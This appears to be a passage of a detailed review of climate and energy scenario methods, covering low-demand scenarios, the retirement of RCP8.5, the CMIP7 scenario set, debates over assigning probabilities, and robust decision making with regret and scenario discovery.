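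The team used an integrated assessment model to find the cheapest energy supply that would meet these demands and keep CO2 emissions from 2020 to 2100 within 390 billion tonnes (Gt). They excluded carbon capture and all engineered CO2 removal. Low-carbon energy grows by about 3% a year in 2050, no faster than in other 1.5 °C scenarios, but it supplies 80% of primary energy because the whole energy system is smaller.

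Forests still absorb 168 Gt of CO2 by 2100, so the scenario avoids only engineered removal. Investment in energy supply is a half to a third of that in other 1.5 °C scenarios. The scenario's total cost is unknown because the team had too little data to estimate the cost of renovations and new equipment on the demand side. The world has emitted roughly 40 Gt a year since 2020 and used up most of the 390 Gt budget, so nobody can now follow the scenario as published.

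Grubler and colleagues call rebound the "big economic elephant in the room". They argue that demand for some services is levelling off in rich countries, where younger generations hold fewer driving licences, and that governments could raise taxes as efficiency improves to keep the price of a journey or a warm room constant. They also found that the scenario still meets its target if demand is up to 50% higher. That margin is reasonable but not large. Energy use per km falls by 70% in the scenario, and if running costs fell by as much, an elasticity of −0.3 would imply over 40% more travel. This probably overstates the effect, since fuel is only part of the cost of a journey and people have limited time to travel.

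### Newer demand-side work and the World Energy Outlook 2026

The IEA sets the pace of change more cautiously in its newer scenario for universal access to electricity and clean cooking. It bases the pace on how fast countries have extended access in the past, and applies cheap, proven methods to comparable places. This approach cannot cover a change that no country has made yet, such as halving the number of cars.

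Evans reports that the *World Energy Outlook 2026* is the first edition with a strong focus on *useful energy*, the warmth, cooling or motion that remains after equipment losses. An electric car needs about a third as much energy per km as a petrol car, so replacing every petrol car with an electric one would cut final energy use sharply even if nobody travelled less. Useful energy would hardly change, which makes it easier to tell a change of equipment from a change of habit. Cooling is on course to overtake heating this year, and it accounts for 40% of the growth in useful energy over the next decade.

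The IEA includes the shift towards electric cars and rooftop solar, which was already under way, even in its Current Policies scenario. In *Close to 30% of cars sold this year* (2026), it expects electric car sales to reach 23 million in 2026, after record sales in nearly 100 countries in 2025. Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026) reports a rapid rise in imports of solar panels and batteries to Africa and Asia.

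Measuring the effect of the shift would therefore require another run in which buyers return to their earlier habits. Such a run would be useful because nobody yet knows how much of the change will last. The IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026) says that the crisis's full effects on sales and policies will take time to appear. A household that bought an electric car in 2026 will probably keep using it for years, whatever happens to oil prices, but a later buyer might choose petrol if it becomes cheap again.

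### Simulated farmers

An *agent-based model* simulates individual buyers, each with their own circumstances. *LLM-Assisted Behavioural and Scenario Augmentation for Agent-Based Energy Adoption Models* (Faiud, Khaleghy and colleagues, 2026) uses one to study when Irish dairy farms install solar panels. In the researchers' existing model, a farm's chance of installing panels rises with the profit it would make, following an S-shaped curve they had already calibrated.

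They asked ChatGPT-5.5, a language model, for three sets of rules that adjust this chance, labelled conservative, balanced and optimistic. Each set weights payback time, grants, payments for exported power, loan terms and electricity prices to produce a score from 0 to 100, where 50 leaves the chance unchanged. Under the balanced rules, a score of 70 multiplies the chance by 1 + 0.5 × (70 − 50) / 50 = 1.2, so a 10% chance becomes 12%. Caps keep the multiplier between 0.6 and 1.6.

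The language model also helped to draft scenarios, such as an energy crisis or the withdrawal of subsidies. The researchers checked and refined its suggestions and then fixed them. The language model was not used while the simulation ran. The calibrated model kept its profit calculation and its curve, and still drew each farm's decision at random.

Across three packages of public support, the conservative rules raised the number of farms with panels in 2040 by about 5%, the balanced rules by 6% and the optimistic rules by 11–13%. In an energy crisis, adoption rose by 12% under the balanced rules. Withdrawing subsidies cut adoption by 8% and public spending by 21%.

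Faiud and colleagues asked the language model for modest, moderate and stronger adjustments, so the steady ordering of the three sets of rules, which they present as evidence of robustness, mostly confirms that the model followed instructions. The "conservative" label is misleading, because even those rules raise adoption. The team did not compare the rules with farmers' actual decisions or with rules written by experts, and acknowledges both gaps. Some scenario results also need explaining, since adoption rose by 5% with weak export payments and by 2% with tighter finance. Each scenario can change several inputs at once, so its name may not describe what drove the result.

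Moving from the weakest support package to the strongest raises adoption by 12% without the added rules and by 14% with the optimistic rules. An official can therefore largely ignore the choice of rules when comparing packages, but not when forecasting how many farms will have panels.

### When public opinion changes policy

In most scenarios, the modeller decides what governments do. *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) instead models climate policy as a result of public opinion. Simulated people support climate policy, oppose it or are neutral, and tend to move towards the views of those around them. The balance of opinion raises or lowers a carbon price. A higher price reduces emissions, which determine warming. People may then notice the warming and change their minds, but they may get used to it if they compare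 the weather only with the past eight years. In the model, clean technologies also get cheaper as their use grows.

Feedback loops between public support and policy can create thresholds. Suppose a parliament raises the carbon price each year only if more than 60% of voters support it, and each rise increases support slightly by making clean technology cheaper. A country that starts at 61% support raises the price every year, while one that starts at 59% never does. Moore said in UC Davis' *How Politics, Society and Tech Shape the Path of Climate Change* that small changes in public support or political responsiveness can sometimes drastically change emissions.

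The team narrowed down the settings by favouring those that reproduced opinion surveys and carbon prices in nine rich countries from 2013 to 2020, and the estimated effect of Sweden's carbon price. They then ran the model 100,000 times to 2100 and sorted the results into five groups.

| Group | What sets it apart | Share of runs | Warming in 2091–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | Emissions peak in the early 2030s and reach zero by 2080 | 48% | 2.3 °C |
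| Aggressive action | Support spreads quickly and technology works well | 28% | 1.8 °C |
| Technical challenges | Same policy as the modal path, but weaker technology | 18% | 3.0 °C |
| Delayed recognition | Opinion and politics change slowly | 4% | 3.1 °C |
| Little and late | Voters split into camps and policy waits until after 2080 | 2% | 3.6 °C |

Individual choices, such as cutting one's own energy use, rarely decided the outcome in the model because their direct effect is small. Even the COVID-19 lockdowns cut world CO2 emissions by only 9–17%, and only temporarily. Personal action can matter more if it makes supporters of climate policy more persuasive. With that effect set high, personal action tipped the world to zero emissions in some model runs, but the conditions for this were uncommon once the model had to fit the data.

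The shares in the table are not reliable odds, because Moore and colleagues drew 11 of the settings from assumed ranges without fitting them to the historical record. Eight years of surveys in nine countries are also limited evidence for the rest of the century, and the model assumes that other countries follow the rich ones after a delay. The study gives better evidence about which links matter. With the same carbon price, weak technology adds 0.7 °C to the modal path, so public support alone is not enough.

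### Assumed or explained

Critics object that demand-side scenarios assume the changes in behaviour they depend on. In the Low Energy Demand scenario, Grubler and colleagues chose how much people would share cars and how large homes would be, and the model then calculated how to supply the energy still needed. The model does not explain why people would share cars, and the researchers leave the modelling of such social change to future work.

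The elasticity formula can be used to find the price rise that would produce an assumed change in behaviour. At an elasticity of −0.3, a 42% price rise would cut driving by 10%. A scenario that includes this cut without a policy of similar strength therefore relies on people wanting to drive less. The scenario can also look too cheap, because if the modeller simply removes the trips, the total includes the fuel saved but not the value of the trips people gave up. Leaving out that value is fair for someone who prefers working at home, but not for someone who has lost the bus to work.

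Defenders reply that leaving out behavioural change also involves an assumption, usually that people will travel further and heat more space as they get richer, as they did in the past. Volts, an energy newsletter and podcast, similarly argues that falling technology costs can shift public opinion, which can change policy and lower costs further, so a model without such loops can mislead.

The reply is correct, but it does not make the two assumptions equally well supported. Grubler and colleagues accept that cheaper, more efficient energy services have always led to more demand, and most of their evidence of saturation comes from rich countries. Someone who expects a break with that history needs to give a cause, such as a tax, a building standard or a better train service.

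Models that explain behaviour also depend on assumptions about it. Moore and colleagues had to assume how strongly people influence one another, even though they did not assume a path for policy.

A modeller who cannot explain a change in behaviour can still run the scenario with all, half and none of that change, and report when it misses its target. The run with 50% more demand is one such check, with demand in 2050 at about 370 EJ, against roughly 410 EJ in 2020. As modelled in 2018, the scenario therefore met its target even with only about a quarter of the assumed fall in demand. This result supports the scenario better than any of the trends behind it.

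## Choosing the range and deciding on probabilities

Running a scenario with all, half and none of an assumed change gives a small range of results, but a standard set of scenarios has to cover a much wider range. Its designers must decide how many scenarios to include, how far apart to place them, and whether to say how likely each one is. For years, many climate researchers mistakenly treated the highest-emissions scenario in the standard set as the likely one.

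### How many, and how far apart

Climate-modelling centres run the same experiments through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), but they can handle only a few scenarios because each run takes so much computer time. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the set for the current round, the seventh.

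The climate varies even without any change in emissions, so climate model results for two very similar scenarios may be impossible to tell apart. For the previous round, researchers proposed a gap of 0.25–0.3 °C between scenarios. The new set runs from 1.6 °C to 3.3 °C of warming in 2100, which leaves room for six or seven scenarios at that spacing. It has seven, but three end within 0.2 °C of one another and two others within 0.1 °C, because the designers also wanted to compare different routes to similar temperatures.

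The width of the range depends on who will use it. An engineer designing a sea wall needs the high end, because houses could flood if the estimate is too low. A finance ministry that wants to know what a new law would add needs a realistic baseline, and the engineer's scenario can badly mislead it.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

After the IPCC's 2007 assessment, climate modellers needed new scenarios by 2010, sooner than other researchers could write new storylines. As a stopgap, researchers picked four *representative concentration pathways* (RCPs). They named each after its radiative forcing (the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other factors trap) in 2100, in watts per square metre (W/m²). RCP8.5 was the highest. The storylines, called the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs), came out in 2017, about five years late.

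*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) combined a large population, slow income growth and modest technical progress with no climate policy. The resulting emissions were at roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy baselines published at the time. That percentile depends on which baselines modellers had chosen to publish, so it does not mean there was a 10% chance of emissions reaching or exceeding that level.

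Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, traced how the misreading spread. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four RCPs without climate policy, so researchers used it to show a world without such policy. Riahi and his co-authors had also described it as a high-emission "business as usual" scenario, meaning that it was at the upper end of such scenarios. Hundreds of papers repeated the label without the qualification, and Riahi later regretted the wording. The RCPs' designers had warned in 2010 that RCP8.5 could not serve as the baseline for the other three, because its assumptions about society and technology differed from theirs.

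SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, has the same forcing level but different social and economic assumptions. Population peaks around 2050 and then falls, while incomes grow very fast with heavy use of fossil fuels. CO2 emissions at the end of the century are about 20% higher than in RCP8.5, and emissions of other greenhouse gases are lower. Modellers could reach 8.5 W/m² with only one of the five SSPs, SSP5. The middle storyline, SSP2, reached about 6.5 W/m² without climate policy.

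### The criticism and the defence

Most critics concentrated on coal. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi pointed out that RCP8.5 needed coal use to grow about five-fold by 2100, and questioned whether the world had that much recoverable coal. The assumption had looked less strange in 2011, after world coal use had risen by nearly 50% in a decade. *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) shows that emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, then flattened and came closer to RCP4.5.

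*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) used the same record to defend the scenario, finding that it matched total historical emissions to within 1% and was the best match to mid-century under current and stated policies. The first finding is weak evidence, because scenarios that start from the same point take years to diverge. The second concerns 2050, whereas critics objected mainly to the coal use assumed for later in the century.

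The better defence of RCP8.5 is that it works as a stress test. Some risks appear only at high warming, and strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in a climate model. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped design the RCPs, calls RCP8.5 a "low-probability, high-risk scenario". According to Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*, the IPCC said in 2022 that high-end scenarios are useful for exploring risks but that authors should not present them as business as usual.

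This defence applies to research on ice sheets or extreme heat, but not to estimates of what a policy achieves, because a high baseline inflates those estimates. A policy that holds warming to 1.8 °C avoids 2.9 °C of warming if the baseline is SSP5-8.5, which reaches 4.7 °C, but only 1.1 °C if the baseline is a current-policy path that reaches 2.9 °C.

Defenders also argued that carbon-cycle feedbacks could make a given amount of human emissions trap more heat than expected, since warming can release more CO2 and methane from soils and permafrost. When researchers fed RCP8.5's emissions into climate models and let the models calculate how much CO2 stayed in the air, forcing in 2100 averaged 8.75 W/m² instead of 8.5. But adding the same 0.25 to the middle baseline of 6.5 would close only an eighth of the gap to 8.5. Modellers can also represent this uncertainty directly instead of using higher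 emissions as a proxy.

### Retirement in April 2026

In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues left emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 out of the new set of scenarios because they judged them implausible, citing the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. They also dropped the lowest scenarios, because these had assumed emission cuts after 2020 that did not happen. According to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*, warming exceeds 1.5 °C by at least 0.2–0.3 °C even in the most optimistic new scenarios, before returning to around that level.

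US president Donald Trump said that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC had made no such admission, and it neither develops nor owns the scenarios. Pielke (2026), a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, wrote in *The Retreat Continues* that CMIP had also found SSP3-7.0 implausible. The April paper describes only SSP5-8.5 as implausible, although its new top scenario ends up below SSP3-7.0.

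In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster estimate that real progress explains part of the fall in the top scenario, about 0.7 °C of the 1.7 °C gap between RCP8.5 and the new current-policy path. They compare that path with the average of the no-policy baselines in the IPCC's database, which gives about 3.5 °C in 2100. This is a fairer comparison than RCP8.5, but it still treats the mix of scenarios that modellers happened to publish as a guide to what would have happened. Before the Paris Agreement, the IEA and Climate Action Tracker also estimated about 3.5 °C, which gives the figure some independent support.

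### The seven scenarios for the new climate-model runs

The design has four rules:

- Each scenario is an internally consistent account of emissions and land use.
- The set covers a wide but plausible range.
- Where possible, climate models start from CO2 emissions and calculate concentrations themselves, which brings the carbon-cycle uncertainty into the results.
- The scenarios run to 2100, with simpler extensions to 2500.

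The CMIP7 scenarios are named for their emissions, not for a storyline or a forcing level. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) analyses the data released on 1 September and estimates warming with a simple climate model, ahead of the full climate-model results.

| Scenario | Design rule | Model and storyline | Net CO2, 2024–2100 (Gt) | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
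| High | As high as plausible, with policies rolled back | GCAM, SSP3 | 3,820 | 3.3 °C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | High until mid-century, then net-zero CO2 by 2100 | WITCH, SSP5 | 2,566 | 2.8 °C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies frozen as of 2025 | IMAGE, SSP2 | 2,814 | 2.9 °C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then net-zero CO2 by 2100 | COFFEE, SSP2 | 1,757 | 2.3 °C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Likely to stay below 2 °C | MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM, SSP2 | 673 | 1.8 °C (1.3–2.7) |
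| Very Low | 1.5 °C in 2100, with as little overshoot as plausible | REMIND-MAgPIE, SSP1 | 310 | 1.6 °C (1.1–2.5) |
| Low-to-Negative | 1.5 °C in 2100 after a higher overshoot | AIM, SSP2 | 384 | 1.7 °C (1.2–2.5) |

Each row is a *marker*, the one model run that climate modellers will use for that scenario. Kikstra, Högner and colleagues (2026), in *CMIP7-ScenarioMIP emissions set and probabilistic climate outcomes*, report that seven integrated assessment models produced about 90 candidate runs. Several models ran each scenario. The organisers chose the run that best fitted the scenario's written description, then discussed the choices with CMIP representatives and potential users.

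Each marker comes from a different model, so any two markers differ in model as well as in policy, and often in storyline. Subtracting Medium-to-Low from Medium therefore does not isolate the effect of stronger policy, just as subtracting RCP4.5 from RCP8.5 did not. An analyst should instead compare two runs from the same model. This should become easier, because *ScenarioMIP-CMIP7 IAM quantification* (2026), the data release for the markers, says the other candidate scenarios will be released later.

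### "As high as plausible" and "as low as plausible"

Van Vuuren and colleagues call a scenario plausible if its likelihood is not negligible. They set no numerical threshold and accept that the judgement is subjective.

In High, governments abandon climate policy and cooperate less, and clean technology gets cheaper more slowly, perhaps because countries cannot easily trade the minerals it needs. The world burns more fossil fuel than the known reserves that companies can extract at today's prices, but less than the estimated total in the ground. Versions of High with the SSP5 storyline often had slightly higher emissions than those with SSP3, but the team preferred SSP3 because a divided, poorer world would find it harder to adapt. High is therefore probably slightly below the highest emissions path the modellers found plausible.

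For the Very Low scenario, the modelling teams judged how fast policy and technology could change by 2030, given what governments have already promised. They assumed that governments would act faster after 2030, within limits on how fast clean technology can spread and how much CO2 can be stored underground. Warming peaks at around 1.8 °C in mid-century.

Low-to-Negative pushes those limits further, storing about 1,750 Gt of CO2 underground by 2150, more than the 1,460 Gt that one recent study considered prudent. That study's range reaches 2,710 Gt, and some of the storage occurs in the extension after 2100, which the team checked less thoroughly. Even so, a reader who doubts large-scale carbon removal has good reason to question this scenario.

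No scenario in the set includes damage from climate change. One reason is to avoid double counting, since other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate that damage. Suppose warming cuts income by 10%. If the scenario already included the loss and an impact study subtracted it again, income would fall by 19%. The team's other reason is that integrated assessment models represent only some kinds of damage, so including damage would give a partial and somewhat arbitrary result.

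The assumption that warming does no damage matters most for High, where warming is greatest. Damage could lower emissions by shrinking the economy, or raise them if people used more air conditioning. "As high as plausible" therefore means plausible if warming does no harm, which no one expects. Van Vuuren and colleagues state this assumption openly and encourage modellers to produce versions that include damage.

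### How the new range compares with the old

Hausfather ran the old and new sets through the same simple climate model, so the differences come from the scenarios, not from changes in climate science. Warming in 2100 ranged from 1.5 °C to 4.7 °C in the old scenarios and ranges from 1.6 °C to 3.3 °C in the new ones.

The new scenarios differ from the old ones mostly at the top of the range. The High scenario emits 55 Gt of CO2 in 2100, against about 126 Gt in SSP5-8.5, and its total emissions from 2024 are half as large. SSP3-7.0, the second-highest scenario in the old set, also warms more than High, reaching 3.7 °C. At the bottom, Very Low emits a total of 310 Gt by 2100, nearly three times the 110 Gt in the old SSP1-1.9, because the world did not make the cuts that SSP1-1.9 assumed.

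How the climate will respond is still very uncertain. *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which describes a fast substitute for full climate models, reports 5–95% warming ranges for 2081–2100 that run from a lowest value of 1.2 °C to a highest of 6.1 °C across the old set, and from 1.2 °C to 4.2 °C across the new one. The ranges for High and Medium mostly overlap, so a planner who prepares only for the central estimate of High could see more warming than that under Medium.

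The shorter range also depends on stopping at 2100. In the High scenario, warming continues after 2100 and by 2150 reaches about the level that the old top scenarios reached in 2100. In *Fool Us Once*, Pielke (2026) calls this kind of use of the new scenarios a "Trojan Horse" for bringing back RCP8.5. He also objects, rightly, that a newspaper article co-written by Hausfather called the scenarios "forecasts". Extending the scenarios past 2100 is a legitimate way to study slow processes such as melting ice sheets, provided that anyone quoting the result also gives the date.

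### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

The dispute began when the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* assigned no probabilities to its scenarios. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that policymakers need to know how likely a dangerous outcome is, and that without guidance on probabilities, users would assign their own.

The new set shows how easily those odds could differ. One reader might give all seven scenarios equal weight and, because four of them end above 2 °C, put the chance of passing 2 °C at 57%. Another might treat every temperature between 1.6 °C and 3.3 °C as equally likely, which gives 76%. Neither method is justified. Three of the seven scenarios have low emissions because researchers wanted to study the Paris Agreement's goals, not because low emissions are likely.

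Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the IPCC's scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that natural scientists can often estimate probabilities from repeated observations, but future emissions depend on people's choices, which are not random events. They feared that probabilities based on expert opinion would look more scientific than they were.

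Whether this reply works depends on who is asking. A government deciding whether to pass a carbon price gains nothing from a probability that it will do so. But a port authority has no control over world climate policy, so for it governments' choices are uncertain events like any others. People estimate the odds of election results, which also depend entirely on choices.

Granger Morgan and David Keith also criticised storylines in *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use* (2008). Adding detail to a storyline makes it seem more likely to most people, although each added detail makes it less likely. If a storyline depends on four independent developments, each with a 70% chance, the chance of all four is 24%. A vivid story also makes it harder to imagine other routes to the same outcome, so readers become too confident and consider too narrow a range.

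The new set partly addresses this criticism. Van Vuuren and colleagues stress that many different societies could produce similar emissions, as in the SSP3 and SSP5 versions of High. But each marker still comes with one storyline, and readers will mostly see that one.

### Two ways to produce probabilities

In *Country-based rate of emissions reductions should increase by 80%*, Liu and Raftery (2021) split each country's emissions into population, income per person and CO2 per dollar of income, and fitted statistical models to the historical record of each. They drew many possible futures from these models and converted total emissions into warming.

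In a simplified example with invented numbers, the world emits 40 Gt of CO2 a year, the economy grows by 2% a year and CO2 per dollar falls by 2% a year, so emissions stay level. If each long-run rate has a standard deviation of half a percentage point and the two are independent, the growth rate of emissions has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. After 75 years, there is about a two-thirds chance that emissions will be between 24 and 68 Gt a year. If fast growth tends to come with fast technical progress, with a correlation of 0.5, the range narrows to 27–58 Gt. The analyst therefore has to judge how the drivers are related, as well as how uncertain each one is.

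On current trends, Liu and Raftery put the chance of staying below 2 °C at 5%. If every country met its pledge for 2030 and kept cutting emissions at the same rate afterwards, the chance would rise to 26%. If only the United States missed its pledge, it would be 18%. These figures answer much of Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection, because Liu and Raftery assign probabilities to growth and technology but treat the policy choice as a condition. The method's weakness is that it estimates current trends from past data, so it cannot predict a change that has no precedent in those data.

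*Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert et al., 2022) combined statistical projections of population and economic growth with expert judgement. A small panel of experts gave ranges for future emissions, including the effect of the policies they expected. Median projected warming was nearly 3 °C in 2100. The calculation required probabilities because the social cost of carbon is an average over possible futures. The resulting estimate was $185 per tonne of CO2, with a 5–95% range of $44–413, compared with the $51 that the US government was using.

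This method can account for changes that have no precedent, but its results depend on which experts take part. Similarly, the shares that Moore and colleagues gave their five groups of futures depend on the ranges they assumed.

Earlier estimates of the probability of RCP8.5 differ widely. Hausfather (2019) cites a survey of energy experts that gave it a 5% chance among futures without climate policy, and a study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus that gave a 35% chance of exceeding it. The two figures measure different things. If the chance of a future without climate policy were 20%, for example, the survey's 5% would become 1% overall, widening the gap.

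### Why the 2026 team declined

Van Vuuren and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios because researchers in the field do not widely agree on the methods and subjective judgements needed, though they acknowledge that probabilistic studies can be valuable. They do expect the High and Very Low scenarios to be less likely than those in between, since both are near the limits of plausibility, and they leave further estimates to later research.

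Their caution about precise numbers is reasonable, but they still judge likelihood. Calling SSP5-8.5 implausible means giving it a negligible probability, and expecting the outer scenarios to be less likely means ranking them. They also say that Medium should not be treated as the most likely scenario, but many readers will treat it that way because of its name and its link to current policy. The history of RCP8.5 suggests that a warning in the original paper will not stop them.

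A decision-maker can state the weight given to each scenario and test how much the weights matter. Some methods for choosing a policy need no probabilities, but a designer of long-lived sea defences may want to know the chance of more than 4 °C of warming by 2150. Hausfather puts it at about 60% in the High scenario and 25% in Medium. If the designer gives High a weight of 10% and Medium 60%, and treats the chance in the remaining, lower scenarios as zero, the overall chance is 21%. With weights of 30% and 50%, it is about 30%. Both answers use the same climate results and differ only because of the designer's judgement about politics and technology. If the designer publishes the weights, readers can substitute their own.

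## Testing a policy against many futures

A national energy plan can depend on a dozen uncertain factors, such as gas prices, building permits and demand from electric cars, and ministers may disagree about the odds for every one. In *robust decision making* (RDM), analysts test a proposed policy before estimating those odds. They simulate it in hundreds or thousands of futures and look for the conditions under which it fails.

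Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed the method for what they call *deep uncertainty*, where analysts do not know, or decision-makers cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely different outcomes are or how to value them. The goal is a *robust* policy, one that does reasonably well compared with its alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best for any of them.

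### The procedure

The people deciding and their analysts first agree on four things:

- the policies the government could adopt
- the uncertain factors outside its control
- one or more models that calculate what each policy would lead to
- the goals by which the different parties would judge the results

The analysts then sample many combinations of the uncertain factors. Each combination is one future, and they test every policy in each future. They look for what the failures have in common, amend the policy and run the tests again. The cycle ends when the parties settle on a policy and accept its remaining weaknesses.

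Ten factors with three possible values each give 59,049 futures, which is too many for a slow model, so analysts often run a sample that covers the combinations evenly. JGCRI's *Experimental Design*, a guide for users of the integrated assessment model GCAM, sets no minimum number of runs and notes that designing the set is typically the hardest step. Lempert and his co-authors advise including doubtful futures. Analysts can later remove an impossible future if it affects the choice of policy, but they learn nothing from a future they left out.

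*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a complete cycle for a water wholesaler in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on large increases in groundwater and recycled water and ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan to 2030 in 200 futures that varied six factors. The agency defined failure as a total cost, including the cost of shortages, at least 20% above its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 futures, and the failures came from three conditions occurring together: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less rainwater seeping into the aquifers, and climate change affecting imported water more than the agency expected.

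The analysts then kept the plan's first steps but added a review every five years, with corrective action if the gap between supply and demand grew too large. This cut the failures to about 30 of the 200 futures. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and stored more water from wet years, and this version failed in 25 futures. Adding every available measure would have removed almost all the failures but would have been harder to carry out. The 200 futures are a spread of possibilities that nobody weighted by likelihood, so the 25 failures do not mean that the plan has a 12.5% chance of failing.

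Adjustable policies also did best in the 2003 study, which tested worldwide environmental policies over a century. No fixed level of effort worked well in every future. The most promising strategy set ten-year environmental milestones, adjusted policy every year to reach them, and relaxed the effort if it became too expensive. The researchers then asked a group of RAND experts to invent surprises that might make this strategy fail. The study did not present the result as a recommendation because its model was too simple.

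### Regret

Analysts need a way to compare policies when none is cheapest in every future. *Regret* is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done there. For costs, the formula is:

Regret = cost of the policy in that future − cost of the cheapest policy in that future

The costs in this example are invented and in billions of dollars.

| | Future A | Future B | Future C | Average | Worst |
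|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of Policy 1 | 10 | 20 | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| Cost of Policy 2 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Regret of Policy 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Regret of Policy 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.7 | 4 |

The two policies cost the same on average, and Policy 1 is cheaper in two of the three futures. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret would still choose Policy 2, because its worst regret is 4, compared with 5 for Policy 1. This rule, *minimax regret*, goes back to the statistician L. J. Savage.

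Another rule is to choose the policy with the lowest cost in its worst future. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) calls decisions based on the worst case often too conservative. Suppose we add a fourth future, a long war, in which Policy 1 costs 50 and Policy 2 costs 51. The worst-case rule now selects Policy 1 because it costs 1 less in a future that is terrible under either policy. Policy 1's worst regret is still 5 and Policy 2's is still 4, so minimax regret still selects Policy 2.

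Adding a policy that nobody would choose can change which policy minimax regret selects. Suppose Policy 3 costs 8, 30 and 30 in the original three futures. It is the cheapest in future A, so the worst regret of Policy 2 rises to 6 while that of Policy 1 stays at 5. Under minimax regret, the government should now switch from Policy 2 to Policy 1. Even without Policy 3, measuring regret as a percentage of the lowest cost reverses the choice, since the worst regret is then 33% for Policy 1 and 40% for Policy 2. Savage himself warned that one extreme and unlikely future can decide the result.

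*Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) describes RDM as inherently a minimax regret approach. Lempert and colleagues define it more loosely. They look for a policy with small regret across many futures and several sets of values, then show decision-makers where it does badly. In the example, that is future B. If A and C are equally likely, Policy 1 is cheaper on average as long as the chance of B is below one in three. A minister who thinks that chance is between 10% and 25% can choose Policy 1 without settling whether scenarios should carry probabilities.

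### Scenario discovery

Nobody can find the pattern in the failures by reading the results of thousands of runs. Bryant's *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* describes *scenario discovery*, which uses algorithms to find the combinations of conditions that could lead to unacceptable outcomes. Bryant and Lempert published a detailed account in 2010.

The most common algorithm, the patient rule induction method (PRIM), starts with a box that contains every future. It tries cutting a thin slice off either end of each factor's range, makes the cut that most increases the share of futures in the box where the policy fails, and repeats. The result is a short description such as "gas costs more than $9 and permits take longer than four years". Unlike a storyline, this scenario is a result of the analysis, and it describes the futures that matter for one particular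 policy.

Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, gives three measures of a good box. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that fall inside the box. *Density* is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. *Interpretability* is higher when the box restricts fewer factors.

Suppose a policy fails in 30 of 100 futures, and the algorithm finds a box that holds 25 futures, 20 of them failures. Coverage is 20/30, or 67%, and density is 20/25, or 80%. Outside the box the policy still fails in 10 of 75 futures, or 13%. Shrinking the box to 15 futures with 14 failures would raise density to 93% but cut coverage to 47%. Widening it to 45 futures with 27 failures would raise coverage to 90% but cut density to 60%. High coverage matters most to a planner who wants to know everything that could go wrong, while density matters more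 if conditions inside the box will trigger an expensive emergency measure, because false alarms would waste money.

EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats Bryant and Lempert's analysis of 882 runs, of which 89 are cases of interest. The first box holds 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage is 51%. But the box restricts six factors, so it is hard to explain to a minister or to monitor in practice. Kwakkel points out that PRIM searches only for density and leaves coverage and interpretability to the analyst. A report should therefore show several boxes from the search, not only the one its writers preferred.

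### 33,750 runs of one climate model

Lamontagne and colleagues (2018), in *Large Ensemble Analytic Framework for Consequence-Driven Discovery of Climate Change Scenarios*, split the five standard storylines (the SSPs) into six groups of assumptions, including farming, energy demand and the cost of fossil fuels, and kept population and income together as one group. They recombined these groups into 3,750 possible worlds and ran each one in GCAM under nine carbon-price policies. Of the 33,750 runs, 33,126 produced a solution.

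The researchers picked out the 100 most expensive runs among those that ended near 4.5 W/m² of forcing in 2100. All 100 had the population and income of SSP3, the storyline of regional rivalry, and 96 also had its farming assumptions. With many people and poor harvests, farmers clear more land, and the energy system has to make up for the resulting emissions at a higher cost. The 96% is a coverage figure, meaning the share of the expensive runs that had these assumptions. Before treating poor harvests as a warning of high costs, a government would also need to know how many runs with the same assumptions stayed cheap.

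Another group of 163 runs ended near 6.0 W/m² despite a high carbon price. All of them combined the population and wealth of SSP5 with the poor harvests of SSP3, so richer people ate more meat and farmers needed more land to produce it. None of the five standard storylines contains this combination, so an analyst who ran only those five would have missed it.

The population and income of SSP3 also appeared in many of the runs that reached 6.0 W/m² with no carbon price, since poor people use little energy. The same assumption can therefore make one climate goal expensive and another free, which is a good argument against labelling a storyline "hard" or "easy" before choosing the goal. As in the direct air capture study, leaving out the runs without a solution (624 in this case) may make the results look better than they are.

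### Judgement in the ranges

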